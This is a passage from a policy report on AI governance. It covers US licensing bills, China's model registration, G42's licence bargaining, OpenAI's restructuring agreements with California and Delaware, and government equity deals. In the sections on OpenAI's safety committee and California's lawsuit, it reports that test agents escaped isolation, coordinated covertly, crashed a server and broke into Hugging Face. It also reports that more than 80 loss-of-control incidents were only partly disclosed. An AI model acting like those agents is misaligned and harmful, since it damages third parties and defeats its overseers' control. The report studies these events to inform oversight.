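The internal bodies could still stop a release, but they no longer had the power to permit one. This need not make models less safe, and a second opinion from people who do not profit from the model is valuable. But the company's own reviewers may do less once they know the government is also checking. Managers may treat government approval as a reason to release a model that the safety team still doubts. Staff could also spend their time on whatever bypass officials have heard about and leave a worse problem unexamined.

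Negotiations also give more influence to the people inside a company who deal with officials. Anthropic has announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whom it had earlier named as a trustee, will become its first chief global affairs officer. A trustee who becomes an executive joins the management that trustees oversee. The June order may not have led Anthropic to create the post, since a company that sells worldwide has plenty of other reasons to do so.

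After June the government made similar arrangements with other developers. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that in September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump that relies largely on voluntary measures such as internal and external safety audits. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports that Trump called the principles "morally binding". A White House group has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external auditors. A developer that ignored these measures would risk being made to obtain a licence, though none of them is legally a licence itself.

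### G42's break with China

A company may change its suppliers, investments and board to try to get a licence. G42, the Abu Dhabi group that invested in Cerebras, wanted Nvidia's best chips, which it could not import without US permission. American officials feared that the technology would reach China, because G42 had used equipment from Huawei and owned shares in Chinese companies.

In December 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the group was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. By February 2024 its investment arm had sold its Chinese holdings, including shares in TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Two months later Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The companies also signed an agreement on security and responsible use, backed by the US and UAE governments. In November 2025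 the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, subject to security and reporting conditions.

G42 made these changes well before it received the chips, so US officials had influence over it as soon as it needed their permission. G42 had other motives besides the licence. It also got Microsoft's money and technology, and it is close to the government of Abu Dhabi, which had its own diplomatic reasons to choose the United States. A frontier developer that wanted to build data centres abroad could face similar questions about its partners.

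### Registration in China

Since August 2023, China has required companies to complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion, which covers most chatbots. This is legally a filing, but officials test the model and can delay its launch, so it works much like a licence. By the end of 2024, they had registered 302 services.

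To meet the requirements, a company must name a person responsible for algorithm security, check its training data and employ enough people to monitor the service. Under a technical standard from 2024, it also needs a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

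A Chinese developer can therefore check its model against most of the criteria before it applies, which Anthropic could not do in June. But many of the criteria protect the state from criticism, and a company can meet those without making its model safer. The system also covers only public services, not research or internal use, so a developer would not need to register a dangerous model that it used only internally.

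### The American bills and Amodei's proposals

Three proposals in Congress would give the government a clear legal basis for blocking a model. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that would evaluate advanced models and could stop dangerous ones. The proposals differ in who would enter the company and at what stage.

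Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organisations would do the checking. Hashim and colleagues see the Act as formalising the Trump administration's current approach. A company's safety committee would have to produce evidence that outsiders could test, and the company could not be sure of a launch date until the regulator approved the release.

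The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or even used them internally. CAISI could limit how fast a developer's capabilities grew and require meaningful human oversight of its research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties, which would give boards a financial reason to listen to the evaluators.

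The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), it would require developers to publish information about their models, write plans for severe risks, report incidents and accept outside reviews. Trahan's revision would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. It sets no binding federal safety standards, so developers would keep more freedom to choose their own safeguards.

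Amodei published his own outline on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists its main parts: risk assessments before a company trains a model or uses it internally, independent tests with a government power to block, and evaluators with "employee-like access". Amodei also suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build the next one. Representative Greg Casar replied that slowing down was not enough and called for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control.

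| Measure | Notice | Criteria | Appeal | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June letter to Anthropic | None | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence | To the under secretary; limited review in court | Withdrawn |
| Chinese registration | Company applies before launch | Published tests of data and answers | Only under general administrative law | In force |
| MONITOR Act | Company applies before release | A federal evaluation | Ordinary court review, unless Congress limits it | Introduced on 3 December |
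| SAFE AI Act | Tests before use; emergency orders could come at once | Government safety standards; "serious and immediate danger" in an emergency | As above; sponsors promise due process | Discussion draft published on 2 December |
| FRONTIER Act | Outside reviews | Developers' own plans; no binding federal standards | As above | July version in committee; revision lacks its Republican co-author |
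| Amodei's outline | Assessment before training; 60 to 90 days before use in AI research | Mandatory safety thresholds | A fair statutory process, as Anthropic asked in June | Blog post |

Any of the three bills would probably give developers better access to the courts than export law does. Judges can normally overturn a federal regulator's decision if it is arbitrary or ignores the evidence, but Congress exempted export controls from this review. A judge may still take months to rule, by which time a newer model could have overtaken the one in dispute.

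The SAFE AI Act's emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months, so the commerce secretary could halt a model before the government had published the standards for judging it. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) uses the words "serious and immediate danger", which would leave officials about as much discretion as Lutnick had in June. The FRONTIER Act's lighter approach has a similar weakness, because a power to block models is less predictable without binding standards.

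California officials proposed a more careful version in November. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the state could halt a model if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. The state would have to use the least restrictive effective measure, lift the order once the danger passed, and then investigate. If federal law had included these terms in June, the government might have had to consider blocking the single technique before shutting off the whole model. The proposal needs approval from the state legislature.

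Precise criteria can also exclude dangerous incidents. The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate House bill, would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But it excludes incidents during structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Two days before the bill's sponsors introduced it, OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. That attack began during a test, so the bill might not have covered it.

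None of these bills is law, and any that Congress has not passed by early January must be reintroduced in the next Congress. Democrats will then control both houses, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes, and Trump prefers what he calls "self-policing". Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) therefore describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain. For now, developers depend on the discretion that the Commerce Department used in June.

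### Licences for banks, reactors and aircraft

Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a licence that would cover the whole company. Under her National AI Charter Act, which she has not yet introduced as a bill, an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress and have to renew it every ten years. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that each board would need a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. An independent chief safety officer would report to the board. Anthropic's Trust and OpenAI's nonprofit would then have to choose some directors from categories set by Congress.

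Jayapal modelled the framework on the oversight of national banks. US regulators review the proposed directors of a new bank before it opens. A bank in trouble must tell its regulator at least 30 days before it appoints a director or senior executive, and the regulator can reject anyone whose competence, experience or integrity it doubts. The European Central Bank goes further and assesses every new board member at the largest euro-area banks.

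Such vetting could keep unqualified people off an AI company's board. It would also let officials reject a director for being too willing to refuse the government, while citing inexperience as the reason. A bank regulator has less reason to do this because it does not usually want the bank's products for military use. An AI regulator would face less pressure to reject directors on these grounds if it were separate from the agencies that buy models.

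The US Atomic Energy Act bars the Nuclear Regulatory Commission from licensing a reactor to a company that foreigners own, control or dominate. In 2012 the commission's licensing board refused a planned reactor at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland because its sole owner was the French company EDF. In 2024 Congress created an exception for owners from most allied countries. A similar rule for AI would give a developer a reason to turn down money from foreign state funds, but could make the developer more dependent on its own government or on a few American technology companies.

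Aviation shows what can happen when a regulator relies on a company's own staff. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets Boeing employees do many of the checks needed to certify an aircraft. These employees act for the FAA, but Boeing pays them and manages their careers. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software that relied on a single sensor pushed their noses down.

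Investigators for the House transportation committee concluded in 2020 that this system had created conflicts of interest and weakened the FAA's oversight. They cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey of employees who did such checks, in which 39% of respondents reported potential undue pressure. Later in 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve these employees individually and made it illegal to interfere with their work.

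The FAA delegated the checks because Boeing had more engineers who understood the aircraft. CAISI has the same problem with frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a rule making release depend on official tests is only as strong as the agency's capacity to run them. It suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, the government could do the tests itself faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. This favours the SAFE AI Act's government evaluators over the verification organisations in the other two bills, if Congress funds enough evaluators. Private verifiers could still work if the regulator assigned them and the developer could not replace one that gave it a bad result.

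### The risk of regulatory capture

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit, which is called regulatory capture. A licence can keep out new competitors, because an established company can afford lawyers and months of testing more easily than a startup. Regulators may also come to depend on the companies for information and future jobs.

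AI developers have given critics reason for suspicion. OpenAI called for the licensing of powerful models, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recalls, and Amodei made his proposals as head of Anthropic, which already has hundreds of safety staff and more than $100 billion in cash. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

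The Commerce Department's record on chips is stronger evidence, because the proposed regulators would belong to the same department. Lau and colleagues report that the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers after months of lobbying by the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The department then approved buyers with ties to blacklisted companies. It had also spent months investigating a major Nvidia customer for suspected smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted it. The case then went to the Justice Department. A spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Congress is still investigating, but the licensing system seems to have been open to pressure from the company with the most at stake.

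Supporters of licensing reply that the government already decides which models reach the public, and that private negotiations are easier to capture than a public process. In June the evidence was secret and one company bargained with one department. A statute could require published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal, which would help competitors and journalists notice favouritism.

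Lawmakers can also limit the burden on small companies. The July version of the FRONTIER Act ties its duties to how much a company spends on AI research, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office. The AI Kill Switch Act applies only to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, and it covers a company that sells access to such a system only if the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These thresholds protect startups until they become serious competitors, which is when an established developer would most want a licence requirement to slow them down. The three main proposals would also leave stronger state laws in place, so a developer that captured the federal regulator would still have to comply with California's laws.

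## What states can demand when they approve a company's legal form

The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have gone to court to stop OpenAI from taking its present legal form, because a nonprofit controlled the company and states supervise nonprofits on the public's behalf. In October 2025 they agreed not to object in return for promises, together called the restructuring agreements, about who would choose OpenAI's directors and how the company would make decisions about safety.

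### Why OpenAI needed two attorneys general

A charity has no owners who lose money when its directors misuse its assets, and the people it exists to help are often too numerous or scattered to sue. State law gives the attorney general the job of protecting them. OpenAI incorporated in Delaware in 2015. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents a Delaware nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

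California's charity law covers nonprofits from other states if they do business or hold assets in California. Citing court decisions from 1964 and 2012, a petition on the San Francisco Foundation's website argued that OpenAI had built up its assets in California and had little contact with Delaware. In a letter to the California attorney general, OpenAI (2025) treated the extent of the office's authority as disputed. OpenAI negotiated with both California and Delaware, so no court had to settle the question.

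The two states had a strong bargaining position because their attorneys general could sue. Even if OpenAI eventually won, the delay might have cost it billions. Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* notes that SoftBank could take back $10 billion of a $30 billion investment if the restructuring did not go ahead.

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review of OpenAI's restructuring plan in October 2024 and hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser. In May 2025, after pressure from Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control. In September the two wrote to OpenAI's board about reports linking chatbots to suicides and, according to Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?*, reminded it that the restructuring plan was still under review. The final California agreement includes a promise to keep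 reducing risks to teenagers, so the attorneys general used a review of the company's legal form to influence its product too.

The states also let OpenAI remove the caps it had placed on investors' profits since 2019. Anything above the caps would have gone to the nonprofit. The restructuring instead gave the nonprofit its 26% stake, with more shares if the company's value grows more than tenfold within 15 years. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* calls the result a modest win on governance and an enormous loss on the caps, because the nonprofit would have received most of the gains if OpenAI had become extraordinarily valuable.

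One of OpenAI's promises, to stay in California, had little to do with the charity's mission. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025), Bonta counted it among the state's gains, and the agreement itself mentions jobs and tax revenue. Keeping a large employer in California does not obviously serve all of humanity, though Bonta could reply that his office supervises the charity more easily if it stays nearby. A state with the power to approve a company's legal form will be tempted to ask for such things.

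### How an ordinary public benefit corporation differs

States rarely have this much say over a company's form, except with charities and companies created by special statute. An ordinary company becomes a Delaware public benefit corporation by filing a charter that names a public benefit. No official judges whether the benefit is worthwhile or the directors are suitable. Stockholders can also vote to give up the status. xAI, then a Nevada company, did not need an attorney general's consent to drop its public benefit status in 2024, a change CNBC reported in 2025.

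In Delaware, only stockholders can sue to make a public benefit corporation's directors balance profit against the public benefit. They must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Parkiet's *Przychód OpenAI o niemal 20 mld dolarów mniejszy, niż oczekiwano*, a Polish news report, puts OpenAI's valuation at $852 billion, so 2% would cost about $17 billion. If OpenAI listed its shares, $2 million would be enough. Anthropic's stockholders have had this lower threshold since its listing in November 2026.

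Stockholders who sued would still find it hard to win. Delaware law protects directors who make an informed decision without a conflict of interest, unless no sensible person could have approved it. Stockholders also have little financial reason to complain that a board has paid too much attention to profit.

Reporting duties are light as well. Delaware's statute requires a PBC only to give its stockholders a statement every two years, although Claims Journal (2026) describes an annual public report as a duty of every PBC. OpenAI promised more than the statute requires when it agreed to report to the public each year.

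### What OpenAI promised

Bonta's office and OpenAI's nonprofit signed a memorandum of understanding on 27 October 2025, and Jennings issued a separate statement with nearly the same conditions. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counts 20 concessions. The table lists the main ones, based on the text from the California Attorney General's Office (2025).

| Subject | What OpenAI promised | Limit |
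|---|---|---|
| Directors | The nonprofit alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors, and it can remove them | Ends if the nonprofit's board gives up its Class N shares |
| Safety decisions | Directors consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests | The agreement does not define which decisions count |
| Safety and Security Committee (SSC) | It can require safeguards or halt a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds allow it | The members are part-time directors |
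| Separate directors | The SSC's chair and, within a year, one more director serve only on the nonprofit's board | All the others may serve on both boards |
| Resources | OpenAI Group gives the nonprofit the staff and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge | The nonprofit has to ask |
| Meetings | Members of a nonprofit committee meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior company staff do so quarterly | The meetings are private |
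| Advance notice | The attorney general gets 21 days' notice of a change of control, a new mission, weaker Class N rights or a headquarters move out of California | The attorney general has no veto |
| Annual report | OpenAI Group reports publicly on progress towards its mission | The agreement does not specify the contents |

The rule on safety decisions still lets directors argue that a profitable release serves the mission, because OpenAI needs money to pursue it. They could also argue that releasing a model widely makes the world safer, as OpenAI has done before, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

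The wording of OpenAI's mission makes such arguments easier. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Earlier versions mentioned safety, but the current one does not. Alnoor Ebrahim, a management scholar at Tufts University, argued in Fortune (2026) that this omission will make it hard to hold either board accountable for safety. Jennings described safe development as part of the mission, which would help her successors in court, but a judge would start with OpenAI's charter.

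The attorneys general preserved most of the powers the SSC already had. OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May 2024 as an advisory body led by four directors, including Altman. A board resolution that September gave it the authority that the agreement now protects. The attorneys general added a rule that its chair cannot sit on the company's board, and Bonta's office must receive notice before any material change to the committee's authority. OpenAI also promised a contract between the nonprofit and the company that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over safety and security actions. Bonta's office was to receive a copy, but OpenAI has not published the contract.

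The nonprofit must approve some company decisions in writing, including a change to the mission, a sale of material assets and, with some exceptions, the creation of new shares that carry a vote on directors. The overlap between the two boards weakens these approvals too.

### What the attorneys general can do about a breach

If Bonta or a successor thought OpenAI had broken the California agreement, they would probably first raise the matter at a regular meeting or demand information. The next step would be to sue in San Francisco Superior Court, where both sides agreed to settle disputes. A judge could order OpenAI to keep a specific promise, for example by appointing a missing director. The agreement sets no fine for a broken promise and does not automatically restore the old structure.

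The attorney general could also argue that OpenAI obtained the state's consent with false information, since the agreement makes that consent depend on the accuracy of what the company told the state. This option is more drastic and harder to carry through, because OpenAI has sold shares since the restructuring on the understanding that it was valid, and a judge would hesitate to take them away from investors who had done nothing wrong.

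Charity law provides a third route, independent of the agreement. The nonprofit's directors owe duties to its mission and the public, and an attorney general can sue them for neglecting those duties. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee whom Obsolete interviewed, thought this partly made up for the overlapping boards. The duties apply to every decision the directors make for the nonprofit, including a decision not to stop the company from doing something dangerous.

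The 21 days' notice gives the state time to ask a court for an injunction before a change takes effect. The period starts only once OpenAI has provided all the material facts, and the attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. OpenAI does not have to give similar notice of safety decisions, so the state would usually learn of a rushed release or a careless test from the company, the press or a victim.

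### The Safety and Security Committee's record

The best public evidence of how the SSC works comes from its chair, Zico Kolter, who testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes the transcript. Kolter said that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its questions and requests for data had delayed other models. He reported no resistance from the company when asked about it.

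The committee has therefore used its power, while the public does not know whether Anthropic's trust has done so. But two formal requests do not show how strong the committee is. Kolter did not name the models or the risks, and a company that already expects to release a model a week late has no reason to resist. A delay that made OpenAI lose a large contract or let a competitor release first would be a better test. In the autumn OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet its safety standards, according to Parkiet. That may have been such a case, but whether the committee made the decision is not public.

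Two months after Kolter's testimony, about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Not For Private Gain's account suggests that the company had several chances to prevent it:

- From 12 May, agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged messages on an improvised board.
- On 27 June, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it was not required.
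- On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server.
- On 7 July, after a repair, OpenAI resumed the evaluations.
- On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, and only then did OpenAI realise that its own models were responsible.

Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier problems, or whether the committee took part in any of these decisions. It also asked whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's Pentagon contract. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing its investigation of the break-in, but that does not show whether the committee was informed or involved in the weeks before.

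The break-in also shows that a power to halt releases can come too late, because the agents did their damage in a test, before OpenAI had released the most advanced model involved. The committee's wider authority covers "model development and deployment", so it could probably have stopped the evaluations on 7 July if it had known about them. But OpenAI has not published its definition of a safety and security decision. If the definition covers only releases, the committee may not learn of a dangerous experiment until it has gone wrong.

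OpenAI last updated its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025, according to Not For Private Gain's September report, so the framework does not mention the committee's power to halt a release that the risk thresholds would allow. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second, narrower framework to comply with California's AI safety law, SB 53, and European rules. The state can penalise OpenAI for breaking the narrower framework, but there is no penalty for breaking the older one, which promises more. Making a safety framework enforceable gives a developer a reason to promise less in it.

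### Staff, directors and the annual report

The SSC's members have other jobs, so they depend on someone else to read test results and follow up on warnings. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company, although it has hired people to make grants. At the Musk trial Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part that ensures safety, even though the nonprofit's committee can overrule the company on safety.

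The agreement obliges the company to provide the people and technology the nonprofit reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board has the final word if the two disagree, so the agreement is not the reason for any lack of staff. If the committee has no staff, most likely its members have not asked for any or the board has not insisted. The committee may also be using company employees informally, which would be better than nothing but would leave it dependent on the people it oversees.

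OpenAI does not appear to have answered Not For Private Gain point by point, but it has since made two changes that bear on the criticism. First, on 9 September 2026, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI, joined the nonprofit's board and the SSC. He attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. The OpenAI Foundation linked the appointment to its commitments to the attorneys general.

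Christiano's appointment met the 28 October deadline for a second nonprofit-only director with seven weeks to spare. California's text refers to "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director", which, read strictly, might have required someone already on both boards to leave the company's. Delaware's version requires only two directors who do not serve on the company's board, and even the critical *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that Christiano's appointment was enough. It also notes that nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on both boards.

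Christiano is more independent in outlook than most new directors. A Ukrainian article that draws on TechCrunch's reporting, *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Dmytro Sizov, 2026), quotes his view that neither OpenAI nor the industry is on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. But a critic commenting on his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* expected the role to discourage frank discussion of AI companies.

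Christiano is also a senior adviser at CAISI and has promised to stay out of its model evaluations and anything else there that concerns OpenAI. The committee therefore has a member who understands such tests, but one of the people who can halt an OpenAI release also works for the Commerce Department, which restricted Anthropic's models in June. The recusal limits Christiano's work at CAISI but would not remove any reluctance to anger an employer.

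The second change was to bring in outside evaluators. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, announced on 16 November, lists Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as evaluators of its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Their findings could give the committee evidence that does not come from management, but these evaluators could not replace staff who work for the committee and can investigate whatever it chooses.

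The independence of the other directors is also in doubt. The agreement requires most of the company's directors to be independent but lets the company's own board decide who qualifies. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run the financial companies Nubank and BNY. Not For Private Gain notes that both companies are significant OpenAI customers, and *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) connects the appointments to a possible stock market listing. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras about two months after the restructuring, while Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, owned shares in Cerebras. ArcaMax reports that the campaign group EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to treat this as self-dealing under California's charity rules. It is uncertain whether those rules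 cover a contract signed by the company rather than the charity.

The agreement requires OpenAI to report "at least annually" without giving a date, but a natural reading would make the first report due by the end of October 2026. OpenAI had not published it by early September, and it is unclear whether it has since. An investor or official who cannot find the report should ask OpenAI for it, since this is one of the few promises an outsider could easily check.

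Most of the others are much harder to check, even for groups that watch OpenAI closely. In September, a year after the agreements, Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 commitments and judged OpenAI compliant with five. It presumed compliance with another eight because it had no public sign of a breach. It suspected a breach of three: the rule on safety decisions, the duty to provide resources and the independence of directors. The coalition opposed the restructuring, so its suspicions call for caution.

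### California's lawsuit of November 2026

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, but apparently not for breaking the restructuring agreement. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes claims that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about safety and letting agents enter other organisations' systems, and that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance. Either claim could be made against a company that had never had a nonprofit parent. News reports of the complaint do not mention the agreement, though the complaint may refer to it as background.

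The suit names both the nonprofit and the company. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, after publicly disclosing only 27. Bonta had served a subpoena on 30 September, evidently because the regular meetings under the agreement had not given his office everything it wanted. According to the Los Angeles Times, the office still complains that OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions.

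Bonta had good reasons to choose these laws. To prove a breach of the rule on safety decisions, the state would have to show what directors were thinking about, or that the rule covered the decision to resume testing. Under the Unfair Competition Law, it can compare what OpenAI told the public with what happened. Unlike the agreement, the law also provides penalties. The state could use the same theory against other developers whose models have escaped their tests.

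The penalties may be small. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant per violation, so 80 incidents would come to $400,000 if each counted once against both. The total could be far higher if the court counted every misleading statement or affected user separately. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations and, as the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) emphasises, wants a judge to order changes to its business practices. Such an order could matter much more than the money, because it might specify how OpenAI must isolate and monitor its agents, and the SSC would then have to work within those requirements.

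OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. Not For Private Gain, a critic of OpenAI, agrees that models from Anthropic and Meta also gained access to other organisations' systems, though it considers OpenAI's incident the most serious. No court has yet ruled on the claims. The agreement does not protect OpenAI from them, because Bonta reserved all of the state's rights when he signed it.

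### What could change the arrangement

California's agreement has no end date, and neither side can terminate it alone. It binds the attorney general's office, so a new attorney general would inherit it. But both states elect their attorneys general, so enforcement could change after an election. A successor could decline to enforce California's agreement or agree with OpenAI to end it, and the agreement's terms don't require a court's approval for either. A tougher successor could demand more at the regular meetings and use the state's other powers to back those demands.

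A stock market listing would put the agreements under more pressure. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 and has signalled that it is aiming for 2027, though Altman said in September that it would be the wrong time, partly because of safety concerns. The agreements do not forbid a listing, and the nonprofit could keep its Class N shares afterwards, much as Anthropic's trust kept its special share. If investors wanted more say over directors, the nonprofit would have to approve the change and give the state 21 days' notice of any material loss of its own rights.

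Campaigners think the state's best chance to act is before a listing. The Economic Security Project and its allies have asked Bonta to commission an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and to reconsider whether its governance protects them from conflicts of interest. Once the public owns shares, a stronger agreement could lower their price, and any attorney general who demanded one would face angry investors. A listing would help outsiders, though, because the prospectus would have to describe the nonprofit's powers and the risks they create for stockholders, and OpenAI would be liable for serious errors.

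OpenAI could not easily escape supervision by moving to another state, because California supervises the charity based on where it operates and Delaware based on where it is incorporated, and leaving one state's supervision would not end the other's. According to Obsolete, OpenAI executives had privately raised the possibility of leaving California if the restructuring failed, although Altman later said that the company would not threaten to leave if sued. Even after a move, California could still enforce the agreement as a contract in San Francisco.

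OpenAI Group could perhaps reincorporate in another state without giving notice, if it copied the nonprofit's rights into its new charter. California's notice requirement covers a headquarters move but does not mention the state of incorporation. Tesla and SpaceX both moved their incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024. The rule on safety decisions relies on a Delaware statute that lets a charter restrict what directors may do, and judges in another state might apply the same words differently. An attorney general who wanted to prevent this should have asked for notice of reincorporation too.

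Private lawsuits can also threaten a structure that both states have accepted. A day after the attorneys general announced their decisions, Musk's lawyer said they could not "sanitize" unlawful conduct, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). Under its own terms, California's agreement does not decide anyone's rights in other cases. The nonprofit still controlled the company in September 2026, four months after Kolter testified at the trial, so the lawsuit had not undone the restructuring by then. But it did make Kolter and Taylor answer questions under oath about how the nonprofit oversees the company, which neither attorney general had made them do in public.

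## When the state takes shares or revenue in return for support

The attorneys general who approved OpenAI's new legal form got promises in return, but no shares. The federal government, however, has started asking companies for shares or money. By late October 2026, the second Trump administration had announced 43 deals involving shares or warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* puts their total at around $30 billion. No frontier AI developer has announced such a deal, but OpenAI has discussed one. The earlier deals show what a government might ask for.

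### Intel's subsidies

The chipmaker Intel was due to receive grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories in the United States. On 7 August 2025 President Trump called for the resignation of Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, over Tan's ties to Chinese companies. Tan met Trump four days later. On 22 August Intel agreed to give the Commerce Department up to 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company, for $8.87 billion that the government had already awarded it. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of that date gives a price of $20.74 for most of the shares and $20.00 for the rest. The average, $20.47, was below the market price.

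In exchange, the government released Intel from duties to reach project milestones, share some of the cash its projects generated, and follow workforce policies beyond what the law requires, according to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 27 August. Intel still cannot spend the grants on dividends or share buybacks, or expand chipmaking freely in certain foreign countries. The government thus gave up some conditions on Intel's conduct in return for a financial stake in the company. A similar exchange with an AI developer whose support came with safety conditions could weaken the developer's safety governance without changing its board.

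The shares carry little formal power. Intel described the investment as passive, with no board seat and no special right to information. The department must normally vote as Intel's board recommends, which protects the directors from dissatisfied stockholders. But it can vote freely on proposals that would break the agreement or damage Intel's relationship with the US government, so it could oppose stockholders who wanted Intel to end that relationship.

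The department also received warrants to buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. It can use them only if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51%. In late October 2026 the government's existing stake was worth about $41 billion, at about $95 a share. At that price, selling the foundry would have let the government buy shares for about $18 billion less than they were worth, at the other stockholders' expense. A state can therefore use warrants to make a strategic decision very costly without having a vote on it.

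### The golden share in US Steel

The Japanese company Nippon Steel bought US Steel in June 2025 for about $14.2 billion. It won the president's approval by promising about $11 billion of investment by 2028 and giving the government a golden share. Nippon Steel's *Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation* (2025) explains that the share pays no dividends and that the government cannot transfer it. The government can appoint one director, and US Steel needs the president's consent to move its headquarters, shift production or jobs abroad, buy competing American businesses or close certain plants.

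According to The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’*, US Steel's charter voids any action taken without the required consent. A company that breaks a contract, by contrast, may have to pay damages, but its decision usually stands.

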